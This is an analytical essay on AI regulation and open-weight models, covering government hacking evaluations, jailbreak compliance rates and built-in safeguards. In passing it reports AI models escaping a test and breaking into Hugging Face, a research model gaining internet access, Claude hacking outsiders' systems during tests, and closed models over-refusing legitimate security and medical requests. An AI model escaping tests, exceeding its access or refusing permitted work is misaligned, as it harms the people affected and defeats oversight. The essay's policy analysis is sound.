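The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described a case that would fit both accounts. A large company might want its current practices written into law, so that it avoids spending more on compliance while its competitors have to spend heavily to catch up.

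The companies reply that they have backed binding state laws. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in California does little to refute the charge that it wants weak rules, because it was already publishing the kind of safety protocol the law requires. Its position in Massachusetts is better evidence against the charge, because it endorsed a version of the bill with outside testing, while OpenAI endorsed the version without it. The accusation therefore fits OpenAI's conduct in Massachusetts better than Anthropic's.

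Karpf's answer is that Amodei "has consistently called for regulation", but only of the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage. If supporting a mild law is taken as evidence that the company wants to escape oversight, and supporting a strict one as evidence that it wants to hold back its rivals, no law it supports could count in its favour. To make the charge testable, a critic would have to name in advance a law that Anthropic would back only if it were sincere. Karpf's preference for liability suggests one, because a company whose model caused harm couldn't satisfy a court by showing that it had already adopted the practices it recommends to others.

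## Whether closing a model prevents harm

Liability deals with harm after it has happened, while developers say that keeping a model closed prevents it. They could be right whatever their motives. Whether they are right depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing its weights would add.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test with six steps, which they based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their examples is an attacker who uses AI to find flaws in software:

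1. Describe the threat and who is behind it. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
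4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools or with closed models. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had succeeded in using an open model this way. They also doubted that a closed model's developer could reliably spot the criminals among its customers, because looking for flaws is normal work for a security team.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against any added risk. Defenders could use AI to check more of their own code and to watch for attacks.
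6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep having better tools, that they would spend money on using them, and that improved models would not tip the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other example, sexual images of real people made without consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and the resulting images had already hurt people. Many of the models could run on a laptop or a phone, so the researchers thought it was generally not feasible to stop them from spreading. They recommended targeting specialised versions and the distribution of the images instead. The worse of the two dangers therefore came from small models far from the frontier of general ability, and keeping frontier models closed would not have reduced it.

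Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models added to it.

The test has limits, some of which its creators point out. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. Also, if each developer compares its model only with the best one already available for download, every release can pass while the total danger grows a great deal.

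### The American advice to wait and watch

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used much the same reasoning in a report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to collect evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act.

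The government has since started collecting the evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, now tests leading open models, as does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But the agency wrote its advice a week after Meta published Llama 3.1, when an American company made the leading open model. Most of the best open models now come from China, where an American rule on releases would not apply.

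### How capable the open models have become

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is still a good example of how a developer can carry out the fourth step before a release. OpenAI trained the larger model further on tasks related to making biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it to solve hacking challenges. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk level. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. However, OpenAI was judging its own release, and it could only use the training methods of 2025, while the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

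Governments have concentrated on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the source of Clark's figure of a four-to-seven-month gap. AISI gave two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest required an expert with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

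AISI's longer test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test is better for ranking models than for predicting real break-ins. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance and thinks it probably underrated them slightly.

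CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise put the model level with February's Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Newer closed models were well ahead. On a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, against 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. But CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A closed model's advantage to an attacker is therefore smaller than these scores suggest, and for some tasks the open model may be more useful.

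A model can also rank near the top in general ability and still be poor at hacking. Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

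That weakness didn't last. In October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes as built on the same base as Kimi K3 with a lot of additional training. Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks that were better protected than the earlier ones. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one network, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, which is too few attempts to separate them. Neither model completed the hardest network.

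The July and December tests were different, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, Moonshot got from one model to the other mostly through further training, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could have downloaded Kimi K3 and tried something similar. So a test on release day measures roughly the least that a published model will ever be able to do.

### Safeguards built into the weights

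Closing a model would matter less if developers could publish weights that stayed safe after other people altered them. Refusals don't provide that protection, though Chinese developers have improved them. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. By the following summer, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved writing working attacks without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

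Moonshot instead tried to remove an ability. Maier praises its "frank account" of measuring how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and deliberately making it worse at this before publishing the weights. AISI's results suggest that this wasn't enough. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42 to run. Moonshot may still have made the model less dangerous, since breaking into a network also takes other skills, but there is no version without this change to compare it with.

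Leaving knowledge out from the start has worked better in biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then attacked the models by training them on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of such material. The models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone pastes it into the prompt or connects a search tool. The study's models were also small, with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3.

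The same approach seems unlikely to work for hacking. A model that writes and repairs software well already has most of the skills needed to break it, and no developer wants to sell a coding model trained without examples of bugs.

### What attackers have used

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Attackers were taking software that security teams use to test their own defences and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

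The resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models, so the attacks involve both open and closed models. Without a breakdown between the two, nobody can tell how many of these attacks would have failed if no open models had existed. Some attackers would presumably have switched to a reseller, which would have cost them more, and a developer can shut down a reseller's accounts once it finds them. But finding them can take weeks, as it did with the accounts that Anthropic says were used to distill Claude. The large attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025 also used Claude, a closed model whose developer was watching for abuse.

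The NCSC's findings change some of the answers that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024. Attackers are now known to use open models, which is evidence for the fourth step. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which goes against an assumption in the sixth step. But the NCSC also found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The added risk from open models is therefore no longer negligible, but so far it consists mostly of familiar attacks that are faster, cheaper and more numerous.

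Nothing comparable exists for biology, where the harm could be far worse. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave people no significant advantage over an internet search in getting the information needed for an attack. Amodei's figures from mid-2025 suggest the opposite, but they come from Anthropic and concern its own models. CAISI's biology questions measure whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. There is very little public evidence to support a confident claim either way about how much today's open models would help a would-be bioterrorist.

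### How much time closing buys

If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, attackers would have immediately had its hacking ability without safeguards. They got roughly the same ability from Moonshot in November, so by this measure withholding the weights delayed them by about five months.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that from January 2026 the best open models trailed by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an earlier figure of about three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that on a separate index for hacking, GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

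| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
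| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |

At hacking, open models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, with no clear trend since the summer. Keeping models closed may gain more time than this, because if the leading American companies published their best models, everyone else could build on them and open models would improve faster. But the estimate applies only to the leading companies, and a company whose closed model is worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro gains no time by withholding it.

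The delay also repeats with each new ability. The next one began at the start of December, when, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed. If the lag holds, people will be able to download such a model between about April and July 2027. The NCSC has told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

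Some defenders can do a lot in five months, as Firefox's developers did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a fix protects users only after they install it, and until then it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital with one overworked technician is much worse off than Firefox.

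A five-month delay helps far less against a pandemic, because by Amodei's own account the response takes years. In biology, a short delay would be useful mainly if governments used it for something quick, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. The delay from closing a model is therefore most useful against hacking, although the case for keeping models closed relies heavily on the fear of biological weapons.

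### What defenders and researchers lose

The companies' July letter claimed that openness helps defenders, and the break-in at Hugging Face that month gave its signatories a good example. When closed models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open one, GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the victim had less capable help than the attacker, because OpenAI had loosened its own models' refusals for the test they escaped from. The law firm adds that closed models often refuse to help security testers who have written permission to attack a client's system, and that running an open model is the only reliable way to do some of this work.

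Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as criminals can. They could both be right, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, employs many people who know how to run an AI model at short notice.

GLM-5.2 was good enough to help Hugging Face even though it, too, was several months behind the best closed models at the time. That suggests defenders can get much of the benefit of open weights from models that trail the frontier. They would still lose something if a new attack required the newest model. For that case, Mishcon de Reya recommends tiered access, with fewer restrictions for vetted professionals in return for real accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic already do a version of this, but it helps only the people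 they approve, and a company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval.

Researchers have more reason to want the newest weights. Some work on how models reason, or on how their safeguards fail, requires looking inside the model, and a team at AISI depends on open weights for this. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments done on them. Built-in safeguards can also spoil a study, such as one that simulates how people insult each other online.

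In June 2026 Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, proposed independent institutions with enough money and computing power to study frontier models, and with secure access to the weights. They object that companies now decide which researchers get access, what they may study and when their access ends. They accept that nobody can enforce safeguards on published weights, so they don't ask for every model to be open. Their proposal would give scientists back much of what they lose when models are closed, but it would take years to set up and wouldn't help a small business that wants a cheap model it can adapt.

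### When a test result justifies keeping a model closed

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that companies and governments should restrict an open model only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less burdensome way. The essay's claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" now looks wrong for hacking. Its standard is still reasonable, and would even allow mandatory outside tests before a frontier release, which is close to what Amodei wants.

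Good evidence that closing a model prevents harm would have to show four things. First, the model can do something seriously harmful once testers have altered it as an attacker might. Second, it can do this clearly better than any model people can already download, because otherwise withholding it would change little. Third, attackers lack the skill it provides. If their main obstacle is getting materials or laboratory equipment, a more capable model may not help them much. Fourth, the closed version is harder to misuse, which depends on its safeguards and on how well its developer keeps out resellers and thieves.

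Claude Mythos Preview met most of these conditions for hacking in April 2026. AISI found that its jump in ability was among the largest it had measured, no open model came close, and the companies with early access used the time to fix flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 met the conditions less clearly in February and doesn't meet them now, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, which is about as good at hacking, or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better. Anthropic could still have a reason to keep Opus 4.6 private if the model is unusually good at biology, but Anthropic would need to show that separately.

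A developer may have to decide whether to release a model's weights before it has good evidence about the biological risks. If its tests can't rule out that the model would help someone start an epidemic, it has a sound reason to delay that release. Waiting a few months for better tests would do much less harm than being wrong, and the developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. But this doesn't justify the delay if the developer never runs the better tests.

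None of this would justify a general rule against open weights. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Nearly all of them are far behind the frontier and don't help anyone carry out an attack. Such a rule would take them away from their users, and it would not cover a closed model with weak safeguards, even one that resellers were already offering to criminals.

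## Whether the warnings are sincere

When Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, he implies that its leaders don't believe their own warnings. Nobody can check this directly, but some evidence is harder to fake. An executive gives up nothing by calling AI dangerous in an interview. An email whose author never expected outsiders to read it is more revealing, and so is a decision that loses the company a large customer.

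### The OpenAI emails

Musk, who had given OpenAI much of its early money, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published some of the founders' emails in its defence, and many more came out through the court case. The online collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date. Both sides presumably picked emails that helped them, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what the founders thought.

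The most quoted exchange took place on January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Someone whose name is blacked out had warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever replied within the hour. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware. It would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

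Sutskever gave a safety reason for closing and a selfish reason for staying open, the reverse of what critics of closed models would expect. OpenAI had no product and no shareholders then, so he had no obvious audience to mislead. The founders had also discussed the danger before the launch. In November 2015 Altman planned for the bylaws to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

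According to OpenAI (2024), the company's own account, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work). In the same email, they admitted letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions.

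In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, gave Musk a competitive reason for closing. He said that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, and that continuing to do research in the open might even be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and run it on far more computers. Musk passed this on to Sutskever and Brockman.

Brockman had written to Musk an hour earlier that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, work harder on safety and give governments advice they would trust more than other companies'. This strongly supports the critics' case, but he also wrote in that email, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He seems to have believed in the danger and to have noticed that a reputation for caring about it was useful.

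The case went to trial in spring 2026. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the most damaging evidence against OpenAI was a November 2017 entry in Brockman's journal. In it, he acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, months later. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's side, in closing arguments, accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first. OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit, provided he controlled it.

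On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, so the jury never answered its central questions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Those questions were whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust and whether the founders had broken it (Fortune, 2026). Answering them would not have settled whether OpenAI's leaders believed their warnings. Brockman's journal is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's promises about its structure, but someone who misled a donor about money could still be afraid of AI.

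### Warnings from people with little to gain

Altman had no AI company when he wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. He added that such a project would "aggressively support all regulation".

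In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then. So he was already planning a call for rules around the launch of his own organisation, although someone sincerely worried would also want the letter to have an effect. Amodei was also worried about AI years before he had a company. In 2016 he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems could cause accidents.

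These early statements make it unlikely that the executives invented the danger to protect a product. They are weaker evidence about 2026, because someone can keep a belief for ten years and gradually stop letting it interfere with business.

Employees who resign have less reason to help their former company. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. Former employees may still own shares, which a frightening story could make less valuable. Some go on to work for organisations that raise money to reduce the danger, so they aren't entirely disinterested. Resignations are also a poor guide to how many employees are afraid, because people who leave for a better salary don't make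 the news. But a departing researcher who accuses the company of recklessness is unlikely to be carrying out its lobbying strategy.

Amodei's warnings seem more likely to be sincere than feigned, because academics such as Bengio and Hinton, and many of his own employees and rivals, sincerely hold the same view.

### What acting on the warnings has cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most expensive example. The company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that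 the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

A purely commercial company would probably have taken the contract. Refusing it did appeal to customers and engineers who dislike autonomous weapons, and in May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Axios. But the company couldn't have counted on that in February, and it was still warning investors in October that the dispute could drive away customers. The refusal is strong evidence that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle. It is weaker evidence about whether they fear homemade viruses or open weights, because the dispute had nothing to do with either.

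OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

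Losing eleven days of training is a real setback when competitors are only months apart. Still, a company with no interest in humanity's future might also have paused, since OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. Carmakers stop production over faulty brakes for much the same reason. But the pauses make it hard to argue that OpenAI talks about loss of control only to influence lawmakers, because it gave up training time over the risk.

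The more than 1,100 employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared on July 28 gave up much less. The signatories Willison names include Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. The signatories feared that AI was speeding up AI research while competition prevented any company from slowing down.

The petition's signatories asked only for government help, and none promised to slow down. A commercial company could even welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone, because it would save money on the race and the leaders would keep their lead. The petition is therefore weak evidence of what the companies would sacrifice, but better evidence of what their staff believe. Many of the signatories presumably own shares whose value depends on fast growth, and a pretence among more than 1,000 people at competing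 companies would be hard to organise.

In October Amodei listed other sacrifices after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises the companies, asked which of Anthropic's actions represented the real company. Amodei said these steps, all from the past year, had been very costly commercially and good for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that they were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Amodei conceded that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each step, and the table gives a plausible one for five of them.

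| What Anthropic did | What it cost | Why a commercial firm might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Claude Mythos | Sales to most customers | Publicity, a shortage of computing power |
| Added strong safeguards against biological misuse | Close to 5 percent of the cost of serving some models | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Refused to sell to companies based in China | Revenue | Less distillation, goodwill in Washington |
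| Supported SB 53 | Political goodwill, when regulation was unpopular | The law mostly required what it already did |
| Gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock | A better reputation before going public |

Some of these motives are probably right, but such explanations are easy to invent. Greed explains the whole record only if Anthropic expected to profit from every one of these steps and from a fight with the Pentagon. OpenAI needs revenue too, and Mowshowitz notes that it was withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic maintained its own.

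### What a commercial firm would also have done

Calvin had his own list of Anthropic's actions. The company had agreed to buy about $500 billion worth of computing, set up a team to design its own chips and devoted a great deal of computing power to speeding up AI research. It had also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and said the company needed the flexibility. That may be true, but Anthropic dropped the commitment as the sacrifice it would require was growing.

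In the dispute that led to June's export controls, Anthropic questioned how serious the security flaw in its own product was. After Claude had hacked outsiders' systems during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

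Anthropic played down both incidents, as companies usually do when their own product is at fault. If Anthropic were simply using fear as a marketing tool, it would have emphasized them. Its warnings about AI in general may well be sincere, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on the company to judge how dangerous Claude is.

Anthropic also loosened its safeguards shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. It said its updated Fable and Mythos models would intervene 85 percent less often on medical or biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers had complained that the first versions refused legitimate requests. A better classifier could produce fewer false alarms and still catch the same attackers, without reducing safety,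 but the percentages don't show how many dangerous requests now get through.

Companies can also contradict in private what they say in public, which is the subject of the next section.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that this worried people inside the company too. The section on risks fills more than 90 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

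The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, even though few companies would tell buyers that the product might kill them. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, and they rarely sue because it warned them too much. A lawyer who believed none of the warning would still have included it, particularly since Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

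Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This is awkward for the theory that the warnings are meant to impress investors, because Anthropic was quieter with investors than it had been in Amodei's essays. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because a danger that justifies new laws should be just as alarming to someone buying the shares.

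According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell their products faster. Somebody who expects rules to protect a company from competition would not put it that way. However, this part of a prospectus lists risks, and Anthropic had no duty to add that the same rules might hurt an American rival more.

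Anthropic also warned that distillation could let competitors sell cheaper products and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. Alibaba and Moonshot, the companies linked to accusations of distillation, both publish open-weight models. Such models are a commercial threat even if they win few customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge just by being available. So when Anthropic objects to a distilled open model, it is protecting its prices and, by its own account, the public.

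Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement to investors that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The company's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, the acceleration that the July petition was about, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' abilities may grow faster than its ability to make them safe.

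Anthropic's legal structure would let it choose caution. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people who generally choose a majority of the board, and a single share that gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't easily force the founders to put profit first. The structure also keeps the founders in charge, which founders often want even when they have no interest in safety.

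### How belief and interest can coincide

Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company, while someone who expects a modest improvement on search engines has neither reason. The industry's founders were therefore likely to include many people who were ambitious and sincerely afraid of AI.

Amodei's strategy makes safety and commercial motives even harder to separate. He calls it a "race to the top" and told Calvin that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. He may be right, in which case buying more chips and winning more customers also serves safety. But people who believe this will seldom have to choose between the mission and the money, and may not notice when they have started to put the money first. Sutskever and Brockman did notice in 2017, when the company they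 were writing about didn't yet exist.

The evidence is strongest that many of the people giving the warnings, including Amodei, believe them. It is much weaker on whether they would accept a large loss to act on that belief when their competitors didn't. Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down unilaterally, which suggests that it wants to avoid having to make that choice.

Whether a warning is sincere doesn't settle whether it is true. OpenAI appears to have been sincere about GPT-2 in 2019, but it found little sign of the misuse it feared. The British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have produced the same scores even if no AI executive believed the warnings. A testing requirement will also catch the same dangerous models and cost a startup the same amount whether the company that asked for it was frightened or greedy.

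A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word, as they do with Anthropic's measurements of how much its models help with biological weapons. If independent testers with access to the models could repeat the measurements, Amodei's reasons for publishing them would hardly matter.

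## What the firms have asked lawmakers for

Much of what Amodei's company asks lawmakers to do is public, whereas nobody can check whether he is afraid. The table sorts the main requests from OpenAI and its competitors by their likely effect. Whatever the company intended, a request can burden rivals, weaken oversight or bind the company itself. Some requests do two of these. For example, a testing law binds the company that asked for it and burdens a rival that has never run such tests.

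| Date | Company | Request | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | OpenAI | Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves under the EU's AI Act | Weakens oversight |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | License the most capable models in the US | Binds OpenAI, burdens rivals |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | Cut the new regulator and most enforcement before harm occurs from California's SB 1047 | Weakens oversight |
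| Summer 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Reject SB 1047 | Weakens oversight |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Override state AI laws and test models voluntarily | Weakens oversight |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Favour countries that keep out certain Chinese chips and models | Burdens rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Leave states free to regulate AI | Binds Anthropic |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Pass California's SB 53 | Binds Anthropic, lightly |
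| April 2026 | OpenAI | Limit developers' liability for catastrophes in Illinois | Weakens oversight |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Let governments block dangerous models | Binds Anthropic, burdens rivals |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Require independent testing in Massachusetts | Binds Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Pass the Massachusetts bill without that testing | Weakens oversight |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Deny the Commerce Department a standing power to halt models | Weakens oversight |
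| October 2026 (leaked) | Anthropic | Require evaluations, but make the government go to court to block a model | Binds Anthropic, weakens oversight |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Require outside testing and a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Binds Anthropic, burdens rivals near the frontier |

This record leaves out most of what lobbyists say in private. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies were less supportive of regulation in private than in public. The October leak is useful because it revealed a draft that Anthropic had shown only to a few congressional offices.

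### A licence in Washington, an exemption in Brussels

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. Critics have cited this proposal ever since. It is close to what Stigler's theory predicts, because a licence controls who can enter the market. But a week later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's blog that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

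In June, Time magazine published documents showing what OpenAI had asked for in Europe. The EU was drafting its AI Act, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave models like GPT-3 a separate, shorter list of duties. OpenAI said it had only been explaining its approach to officials who asked. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

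These two requests are less contradictory than they look, because the licence would have applied mainly to future models, while the high-risk label would have applied to a product OpenAI was already selling. Neither request, if granted, would have burdened the company much in 2023.

Altman had dropped the idea of licences by May 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system in which the government approves AI in advance, he said it would be "disastrous". By the summer of 2026 he was again open to mandatory testing, in the right form. Someone who wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out would have had little reason to drop the idea in 2025, when DeepSeek had just become a serious competitor.

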